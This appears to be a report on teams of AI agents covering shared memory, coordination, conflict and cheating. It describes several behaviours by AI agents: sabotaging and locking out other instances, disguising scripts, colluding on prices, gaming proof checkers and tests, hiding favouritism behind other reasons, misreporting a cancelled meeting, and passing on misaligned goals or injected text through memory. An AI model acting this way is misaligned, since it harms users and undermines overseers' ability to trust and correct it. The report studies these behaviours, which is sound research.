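The Japanese company Rakuten reports 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors with memory, at 27 per cent lower cost. Wisedocs, which processes documents, says memory made its verification 30 per cent faster. These figures come from Anthropic's marketing pages, which do not describe the tests behind them. The figures are decent evidence that some customers find shared memory useful, but not of how much a typical customer would gain.

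### A grader that does not see the reasoning

For some jobs, customers want less sharing. After an agent writes a report, its context window still contains its reasons for every choice, which can make its mistakes look sensible to it. Anthropic therefore sells a feature called outcomes, in which a separate instance checks the work.

According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the customer writes a rubric, a list of criteria the finished work must meet. The service then starts a grader with its own context window. The grader checks the work against each criterion and explains any failures, and the writing agent revises. The default limit is three rounds, and the customer can raise it to as many as twenty.

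*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) gives a worked example in which an agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The rubric required the brief to state a named charging company's profit or loss and cite the company's official annual or quarterly report. The first draft cited a news article, and the second cited an official-looking press release on the US financial regulator's website. The grader rejected both drafts and accepted the third, after about 13 minutes in total. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader with a vague rubric tends to approve everything.

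In Anthropic's tests, the outcomes feature raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop. Anthropic does not say how much of this gain came from the separate context window and how much from the detailed rubric. The separation is also incomplete. In the worked example, the grader and the writer had the same model and tools, so they may share blind spots, as Drexler's argument about diversity implies. Shared memory can weaken the separation further. Spiral, a writing tool that uses outcomes, takes the editorial principles in its rubric from memory, so a false note there could mislead the writer and the grader in the same way.

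Managed Agents also offers an advisor, a second model that helps the lead agent with planning or a final review. The service sends the advisor the lead agent's whole conversation so far. That context is useful for planning advice, but it makes the advisor's review less independent than the grader's.

### How a false note spreads

A mistaken note in a memory store can mislead every later session that reads it, whereas a mistaken message from one Claude Code session to another may affect only the session that receives it. Prompt injection becomes more dangerous for the same reason. A session may copy planted text from a web page into its notes, and later sessions will find the text in their own memory, without the suspicious page it came from.

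A saved note can do harm even without an attacker. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The model finished the chore and could save a note for later sessions.

The researchers then loaded these notes into fresh sessions with 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In one, the agent had to handle a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. In 200 of the tasks, inspecting the files revealed a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, the agent could discover the problem by running a check itself. An action counted as unsafe if the agent took it without asking or checking.

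Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1 per cent of episodes. With memory notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81 per cent and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task. One of Sonnet's notes recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions and ended "Just proceed", but omitted that the permission concerned a trivial chore. A review of 599 notes rated 93 per cent as broader than what the user had said.

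The full transcript of the original session usually did less harm than the note, with unsafe rates of 10 to 60 per cent. Liang and colleagues did not test dreaming, but this result raises concern about it, because dreaming also turns transcripts into notes and could leave out the circumstances in which an instruction was meant to apply.

In another experiment, models correctly updated some outdated software tests and wrote notes about the procedure. They later came across a correct test that had detected a broken safeguard. In 82 per cent of episodes, Claude Sonnet 5 with its notes altered this test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3 per cent without memory. The effect varies between models. On a benchmark of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, notes raised the cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 18 to 19 per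 cent for the stronger Claude Fable 5.

The researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to expose this failure and put the notes directly into the context window. In a Managed Agents store, an agent would first have to open the right file, and it might also find a second note that corrected the first. The rate of harm in such products is therefore unknown. But having to open a file offers only limited protection, because an agent that finds its notes useful will read them often.

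One remedy is to record where each claim came from. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for condensing past sessions into memory, most of them adapted from existing memory products. In one version of each test claim, the user stated it; in the other, it came only from a source such as an outside document, without the user's confirmation. The models saved 26 per cent of the unconfirmed claims, and about two-thirds of those looked more authoritative in memory than their source justified. In a test that ran from saving a claim to acting on it, automatic source labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to zero and barely changed how often the agents completed legitimate tasks.

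Anthropic's version history records which session wrote a note. This helps someone investigating later, but an agent that opens the note apparently sees only its text.

Adding a second agent does not help much if it reads the same store. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) had three agents share a store containing a revoked fact. The first agent to act did something unsafe in 354 of 810 runs, and in 352 of those 354 at least one later agent did too. When a filter removed revoked facts from everything the agents read, no agent acted unsafely in another 810 runs. The filter had to cover every read by every agent. A Managed Agents customer can delete a false note from a store, but copies may survive in running sessions or in a store that an earlier dream produced.

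### How far a store lets sessions act together

Memory stores mainly supply one of the six conditions for acting together, memory that outlasts a session, which Claude Code's teams largely lack. They also provide a channel, and instances don't need to find one another because a session can read what earlier ones left by opening the folder. The lead agent divides the work within a session, but separate sessions can arrange this only through the notes. Trust is the weak point, since an instance may believe a note just because it is in its own memory.

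Sessions get their common goal from the customer's task, but a shared memory store can also carry a different one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals through their instructions. The agents could save those goals in memory for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. A customer who wants to keep sessions apart therefore has to control every folder the sessions share, including those not meant for memory.

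## Sixteen instances writing a compiler, and when larger teams help

Claude Code and Managed Agents let instances communicate, and the customer's task gives them a common goal, but several instances don't necessarily get more done than one. Teams of agents have finished some very large projects. In controlled tests, though, a team often does no better than a single agent, and sometimes does much worse.

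In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes one of the successes. In early 2026 Carlini had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. They worked for two weeks without internet access. The project took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three processor families, and it passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

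### Dividing the work without a lead agent

Carlini's agents had no lead agent and no way to message each other. Each ran in its own container, but they all shared one Git repository, which stored the project's files and let them combine their changes.

An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file named after it, such as parse_if_statement.txt, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to choose again. The agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted the claim. Carlini let the agents pick their own tasks, and they usually took the next obvious problem.

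A program restarted each agent as soon as its session ended. If the agents ran around the clock, a fresh instance took over every 2.7 hours or so. Carlini told them to keep detailed progress files for their successors, and when stuck on a bug they often listed the fixes that had already failed. Even so, each new instance spent significant time getting its bearings. Over the whole project, the model processed about 14 tokens of input for every token it wrote. (A token is a word or part of a word, and vendors charge by the token.)

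Carlini also gave some agents special jobs. One merged duplicate code, because instances frequently rewrote functions that already existed. Others worked on speed, documentation and the overall design.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

At first the work was easy to divide because the test suite contained hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could pick a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

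This arrangement failed on the Linux kernel because compiling it is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini got around this with GCC, a long-established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could switmore of those files to GCC to narrow the search. Suppose Claude's compiler mishandles 10 files out of 1,000. Agents that use it for all 1,000 will all hit the same failure first. An agent that uses it for 50 random files will usually get one faulty file or none, and two agents that each get one will probably get different ones.

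Carlini, not the agents, diagnosed the problem and designed the remedy. The remedy also needed a finished compiler to compare against, and a team writing a new kind of program would have no equivalent.

The compiler still needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Chris Lattner, the creator of the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Lattner was generally impressed but compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might write.

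Carlini did not test one agent working alone with the same budget, so it is hard to say how much using a team helped. The model certainly mattered, since the previous version, Opus 4.5, could produce a working compiler but could not get it to compile any large real project.

### Cursor's move from equals to planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, ran much larger teams at around the same time, and its first design failed. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal status that coordinated through a single shared file, which recorded who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Carlini's agents probably avoided this delay because each task had its own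 claim file.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of the project. Carlini's agents did better as equals, perhaps because their test suite kept giving them specific problems to solve.

Separate roles solved most of this, after several attempts. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that Cursor first had a planner write the whole plan in advance for an executor and its workers. That system was too rigid and could go no faster than its slowest worker. Cursor next combined planning and execution in one agent, but it had so many duties that it sometimes stopped launching workers, did their jobs itself or declared the project finished too early.

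In the final design, a root planner creates tasks but writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the files and sends a written report to the planner that requested the work. Workers do not communicate with each other and have no information about the larger system.

With this design, hundreds of agents at a time spent about a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines, peaking at around 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. Those figures measure activity better than quality, and Cursor never intended the browser for outside use. Lin found that requiring perfect code before every commit brought the whole system to a halt, because many agents would try to fix the same small error and interfere with each other's fixes. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady error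 rate, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release.

Cursor removed the links between workers because the system ran better without them, which is roughly what Drexler expected of good engineering. But the workers are not fully isolated, because they share a repository and can read each other's uploads.

### Controlled comparisons with a single agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team beats one agent with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They ran 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five layouts. The layouts were a single agent, independent agents whose answers a program simply joined, a central lead with helpers, a group that debated as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. Most teams had three or four members.

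The table gives the average score of the single agent and the relative change for the best and worst team layouts.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
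| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read the regulatory news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and a lead can combine what they find. Tasks in the PlanCraft benchmark don't divide well. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary and only used up the budget. Across all benchmarks and team layouts, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent.

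Kim and colleagues also concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45 per cent. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which is a raw score of about 45 per cent.

The exact threshold deserves little confidence. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 is no longer significant (*p* = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench also shows that a low score doesn't guarantee that a team will help. The looser claim that a team helps less when one agent already does well is much more plausible.

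### What newer models have changed

The finding that independent agents do worse than a single agent does not hold for some newer models. Kim and colleagues later ran the web research benchmark with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Independent agents did 22 per cent worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2, but 11 per cent better with Gemini 3 Pro and 6 per cent better with Flash. The best team layouts improved on the single agent by about 40 per cent for both Gemini models and 7 per cent for GPT-5.2, which had the strongest single agent. These tests covered only web research, so it is unclear whether teams of newer models still do so much worse than a single agent on PlanCraft.

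Studies from 2026 support the looser claim about strong single agents. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared teams with single agents at finding defects in a financial review task. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the team found more defects than the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the single agent found every defect, while the team missed two and raised 15 more false alarms. The teams used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens as the single agents. *PACE* (2026) reviews several other comparisons from 2026 in which a single agent, or a simple vote among separate answers, matched or beat a debate that used the same amount of compute.

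Most of these models had no special training for teamwork. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations where one instance acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All the instances have the same weights, share files and a message board, and receive the same reward for the group's result. The full team beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher across all 16. Two models without this training did worse as a team on 12 of the 16, though they may simply have struggled with unfamiliar software.

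Much of the gain came from writing more tokens. A single agent that had to write as many tokens as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of the gain but took about three times as long, so speed is the better argument for these teams. The teams did not help with coding, and on one set of command-line tasks the score fell from 48 to 42 per cent.

During training, the organisations also moved towards a structure like Cursor's. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as lead engineers rose from about 1 to 11 per cent, and the chief executive came to rely on the leads to track progress. Unlike Cursor's planners, the leads did much of the building themselves.

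Training for teamwork also made the agents less likely to report problems to humans in two of three test scenarios, though they still refused harmful actions almost without exception. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in the training rewarded it, but they did not test that explanation.

In September 2026, OpenAI used the largest team so far, about 10,000 agents running at once, to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People initially divided the work by asking some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement, and cost millions of dollars. Very large teams can therefore succeed when someone can afford them and the problem has many lines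 of attack.

### What coordination costs

Agents that message each other use tokens they could have spent on the task. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a team with a central lead needed 28, and a hybrid team needed 44. They estimated that doubling a team's size roughly triples the total number of turns. They concluded that under a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four each have too little left to reason well.

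That limit depends on the token budget, which averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Sessions in the compiler project averaged about 70,000 output tokens, so the fixed overhead of coordination mattered far less. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of web development teams, found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents.

Summaries also lose information, and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a dispute about how much this matters. Tran and Kiela rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a summary cannot contain more information about a problem than the text it summarises. They argue that, with equal budgets, one agent that keeps the full text should therefore use information more efficiently than a team that passes summaries. Another group, however, proved that a team's relative advantage grows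 as tasks become longer and broader.

Both can be right, because a single agent also gets worse as its context window fills up. Suppose a fresh agent fails at 2 per cent of steps and an agent with a very full context window fails at 6 per cent. Handing each step to a fresh agent is worthwhile if the handoff itself causes failures in fewer than 4 per cent of steps. If handoffs cause more failures than that, and the single agent never gets worse than 6 per cent, splitting the job will not help, however long the job is. In its work on long-running applications, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed fresh starts, and that the handoff note had to contain enough for the next instance to continue.

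Finally, agents can build on one another's errors. If each of ten agents in a chain gets its part right 95 per cent of the time and nobody checks, the whole job succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from forecasting. In one, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In the other, an agent with the correct minority view gave way to criticism from its peers.

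Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a central lead. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed at 63 per cent of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53 per cent.

### What stays hard with a channel and a common goal

Communication does not seem to be the main obstacle for teams of agents, because few of their failures come from agents not sharing what they know. In 2025, Mert Cemri's team at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown in which agents withheld information in only 0.8 per cent of cases and ignored another agent's input in 1.9 per cent. Needless repetition of steps accounted for 15.7 per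 cent, and actions that contradicted an agent's own reasoning for 13.2 per cent. More broadly, 44 per cent of failures came from the design of the system, 32 per cent from misalignment between agents and 24 per cent from poor checking of the work. When the same categories were applied to newer models, wrong verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

A workable division of labour therefore remains the hardest of the six conditions for acting together. Carlini had to redesign the tests before 16 agents could work on one kernel, and Cursor went through several designs. Memory that outlasts a session is easier, since progress files and handoff notes work reasonably well, though they use tokens and leave things out. Trust is still a problem even when every agent is honest, because each has to judge whether another agent's work is correct. Finding one another is the easiest,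 because the software that starts the agents also connects them.

A group of instances pursuing its own aim would face the same difficulties, with no engineer to reorganise its work. This gives some protection against long, intricate plots. The protection is weaker if the developer has trained the model to organise teams, as Zarov and colleagues did, and it hardly applies to joint behaviour that needs no division of labour, such as copies overlooking the same things because they share blind spots.

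## Claude instances given conflicting instructions

The 16 instances that wrote the compiler all worked for one person on one task. Other copies of a model will work for different people, whose wishes may clash. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published in August 2026, tested how Claude instances behave when they do. In one experiment, three instances sabotaged each other's work. In another, instances told to maximise their own profits agreed on prices with competitors.

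### Three instances and one program

The researchers put a program written in Python on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. They ran three instances of the same model in Claude Code, each on a separate virtual machine, and told each to convert the program to a different programming language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. Only one version could replace the original, so at most one instance could carry out its instructions. At first, no instance had any indication that the others existed.

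The instances also had administrator rights, so they could stop other users' programs and lock those users out. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and followed each episode for four hours. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and the more capable Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

If the Rust instance installs its version and later finds a Go version in its place, the cause could be an accident, a colleague's legitimate work or an attack. But instances of every model quickly assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept doing this automatically. Some disguised the scripts as harmless software or as another instance's work.

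The conflicts probably escalated partly because each instance's efforts to protect its own work looked like attacks to the other. A script that reinstalls the Rust version whenever it disappears protects the Rust instance's work, but it also destroys the Go instance's work every time it runs. This gives the Go instance stronger evidence that somebody is working against it.

### How the conflicts ended

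Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one instance won by force, usually by locking the others out. In others, all but one instance gave up. Some ended in a truce, in which all three instances agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. The remaining episodes were still unresolved after four hours.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98 per cent) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved when time ran out, with dozens in the latter group. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

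The 98 per cent figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some, a Mythos instance locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce, and Anthropic counted these as truces too. Anthropic says that the Mythos models often won by force before they resolved the conflict constructively, and that more capable models may resort to force sooner. People who relied on the program could therefore have faced a few hours of disruption even in an episode counted as a success.

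Truces became possible once the instances understood that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers had not provided any way to communicate. The instances improvised by leaving messages in text files and in the notes attached to saved code changes. Many apologised, removed their sabotage scripts, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 instance wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

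In several Mythos 5 episodes, the instances instead held a contest to see which language made the program run best. One Rust instance reasoned that Rust would probably win, and that it should avoid appearing to pick a measure that suited it. The Go and TypeScript instances lost and gave up their tasks, so, as the commentary observes, two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. A human manager might also have chosen a single language, but the instances lacked a manager's authority to overrule the other two requests, so the truces that asked for a human were better for the users. Anthropic does not say what share of truces asked for one.

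Without an orchestration product, the instances created several of the six conditions for acting together. They discovered one another through changes on the shared machine, and they used text files to communicate and keep a lasting record. Orchestration products would have made this faster. The instances had no common goal until they agreed on one, and they had little reason to trust each other after the sabotage. But a truce requires hardly any division of labour, which was the hardest condition for the compiler team to meet.

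A truce requires instances to disclose what only they know, and another Anthropic experiment suggests that most models are poor at this. Groups of four instances chose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while individual members held facts that pointed to the right one. A single instance with all the facts was right nearly every time. Over 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent. This difference may help explain why Mythos 5 reached truces so well, although these groups had no conflict to settle.

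### Ignorance or instructions?

The clearest test of whether ignorance caused the conflict would be to tell the three instances about each other at the start and leave their instructions unchanged. Anthropic does not report such a test. In its results, the instances noticed each other early and then fought, in some cases for the full four hours, so discovering the others was not enough to prevent conflict. They lacked an explanation of what the others were trying to do. Telling each instance that two other agents are working there might therefore help much less than also giving it the other agents' instructions.

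*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, in 30 combinations of model and agent software, on 268 tasks that each required something another task was already using, such as a graphics processor or a meeting room. The agents deliberately interfered with the existing task in 57 per cent of runs, and in 78 per cent of those runs they had explicitly recognised the conflict. One agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free the room for a client, then reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

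The researchers then added a sentence telling the agent that the environment was shared and asking it not to affect existing work. This reduced deliberate interference by only about 7 percentage points, to 50 per cent. Agents recognised the conflict about as often as before, so the improvement came from how they acted after recognising it. Without the extra sentence, Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, had the lowest interference rate, at 32 per cent.

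The existing task in these tests was a program or a booking, which could not reply. An instance might treat another agent better if that agent could explain itself or negotiate. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a simple notice would have prevented most of the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment.

Conflict can also arise without contradictory instructions. In another of Anthropic's experiments, instances managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. A communication channel might have prevented much of that waste by letting the instances take turns. Taking turns would not have helped the three instances with the Python program, because two of them would still have failed.

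It is probable that the instructions created the conflict over the program and that the instances' ignorance of each other's aims made it longer and nastier. The administrator rights made it more destructive. The researchers chose both the instructions and the rights, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often such conflicts happen in ordinary use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but does not describe the case.

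### Agreeing on prices

The market experiment used a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. Three to eight instances each tried to maximise their own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10.

Suppose three sellers serve 120 buyers who each want one unit. If all three sellers charge 14, each sells 40 units and makes a profit of 160. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 sells all 120 units and makes 478.80. But the others will respond, and if they keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards 10 and nobody makes a profit.

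When the game is repeated, a seller has to weigh one large profit now against a share of the profits in every later round. Let *n* be the number of sellers and *d* the value of a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. If any price cut would permanently end the agreement, keeping to it pays when *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so larger groups should find an agreement harder to maintain.

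When the instances had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, which would be illegal for human companies in many countries.

Anthropic reports that the instances still colluded after it removed all direct channels. They could see each other's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny. This evidence is weaker, because competition can also bring sellers with identical costs to the same price. How far above 10 the price stayed matters more, but Anthropic does not report that, or whether groups of eight colluded less than groups of three.

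The instances could reach these agreements without any loyalty to each other, because a high price helped each one follow its own instructions, at the buyers' expense. With the Python program, by contrast, at least two instances had to give up their instructions to reach an agreement. A customer who gives competing instances separate goals therefore cannot rely on competition to stop them from cooperating if they can all gain from a deal.

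But being alike does not guarantee that copies will reach a deal. Anthropic also had instances play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. Although the instances could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Whether shared weights produce shared loyalty

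The three instances with the Python program did not act as one agent, but they may not have known that they were copies. One Mythos Preview instance worried that locking the others out could harm "real colleagues", so it may have thought they were people. The experiment shows that shared weights do not automatically make instances recognise and help each other, but not how these instances would have behaved if they had known they were copies.

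Even an instance that did know might not regard a copy as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several things a model could identify with, including its weights, its model family, its goal and its current deployment. An instance that identified with its weights would have little reason to care which of the three versions replaced the Python program, whereas one that identified with its goal would care a great deal. The behaviour Anthropic observed is a better fit for identification with a goal.

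Instances of the same model have cooperated across separate runs in other circumstances. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 instances used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across test runs. These instances presumably had similar tasks, so a shared goal could explain their cooperation as easily as shared weights.

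Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, separated the effect of being the same model from the effect of having the same name. In a simulated purchasing task, Claude Opus 4.8 could give resources to another agent. It did so 51 per cent of the time when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, and 15 per cent of the time when the agent was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Across the combinations of name and model, only the name had a clear effect.

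Claude seldom gave an agent's name as its reason for helping or refusing. It usually said that it helped agents called Claude to maximise efficiency, and that it refused other agents because it needed to focus on its own task. Someone who read only these explanations would probably miss the favouritism.

Shared weights do not always lead to this favouritism. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated its own family better on average, but xAI's Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. Grok was also the most willing to give up its places in a shared computing queue to another agent, while Claude was among the least willing. Even in the purchasing task, Claude refused an agent with its own name about half the time.

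Other experiments suggest that past behaviour matters more than group membership. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put agents from 18 OpenAI and Claude models into small societies with arbitrary group names. The agents played ten rounds of a game in which they shared points, then made single decisions that tested for favouritism. When a decision required giving something up, the group name alone had little effect. Agents favoured their own group mainly after seeing its members favour each other, and did the opposite after seeing members favour the other group. The stronger models gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group's when the two conflicted.

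The two studies are compatible, because a model has no associations with an invented group name before the game starts, but it has associations with "Claude" from training. In the conflict over the Python program, each instance could judge the others by their sabotage. If past behavior matters as much as it seemed to in these societies, a shared name might have done little to calm the conflict once it had begun.

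*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models are more inclined to favour their own group when the group is AI rather than human. It notes that developers' published guidelines describe in detail how models should treat users, but do not settle how much weight models should give another agent's answer. It is therefore unclear whether training causes this favouritism or merely fails to remove it.

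Orchestration products may strengthen the effect of a shared name. Claude Code labels messages that come from another Claude session, and this kind of label made Claude more generous in the purchasing task. Claude might show the same generosity to a script that sends messages under that label.

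## Experiments in which cooperating agents spread shortcuts

The instances that agreed on prices were following their instructions to maximise profit, but agents in three studies published between September and November 2026 broke an explicit rule. In two of these, the agents were reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In the third, pairs of agents approved each other's work without the required evidence.

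### A hundred agents and a weak proof checker

To see how a large group of agents would do mathematics together, Google DeepMind gave 71 problems to 100 instances of Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic (Clark, 2026). The problems ranged from simple exercises to unproved conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. DeepMind told them not to cheat and warned that any attempt to get around the checks would earn no credit.

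The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the checker accepted a proof, the system added it to the library, where every agent could study it.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the checker. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that the checker did not fully verify that a proof established the intended statement, so an agent could turn a hard problem into a trivial one and still pass. The trick spread through the library and later through private messages. Within 27 minutes, agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, about twice as fast as the first 37.

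Of the 100 agents, 62 never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 that did, 24 refused to cheat and raised alarms, and 14 cheated. Nine of those 14 ignored the rule outright, and the other five refused at first but gave in later.

A small minority could do so much damage because the first accepted proof permanently closed a problem. Honest agents lost problems they were still working on, which pushed some of the five converts to cheat. They had also seen cheating go unpunished. One concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

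### What the whistleblowers could do

Some agents acted against the cheating, although nobody had asked them to police each other. After losing a difficult problem, Prover-beta looked in the library and found out why. It warned three other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped work until somebody restored the system's integrity. Prover-rho tested the flaw for itself, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Others asked the organisers to take away credit from the agents that had cheated and reopen the problems.

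Several agents also proposed sensible fixes. One was to compare the final theorem with the intended statement in an isolated environment, which would address the cause better than forbidding more commands. Some agents that had used the exploit also submitted fixes, so the four groups were less distinct than they appear from the percentages.

None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not remove a false proof, block another agent or reopen a problem, and their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run.

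The researchers nevertheless argue against removing official channels between agents. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes their view that agents without such channels will set up hidden ones, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face intrusion. The whistleblowers also needed the library to discover the fraud. But the reports describe no run without a library, so the effect of removing it is unknown. Prover-theta could still have taken many problems without it, because it found the flaw alone. The other cheats would have had to find the flaw themselves, which would probably have slowed them a great deal.

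The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but the published figures describe only one run, and every agent used the same model. One whistleblowing agent also suspected that the experiment was an alignment test, which may have made it more scrupulous than it would be in real work.

### One faulty test and 20,111 submissions

DeepMind observed only one chain of events, so it is hard to tell why agents copied the exploit. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied one factor at a time in 17 experiments, and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The total of 20,111 "agents" is the number of submissions, so an agent that worked for several rounds is counted once per round.

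Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. Suppose the task is to add two numbers and one test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail that test, but an agent could cheat by writing a program that returns 5 when given 2 and 2 and adds normally otherwise. The instructions prohibited this and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

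Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, while the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated.

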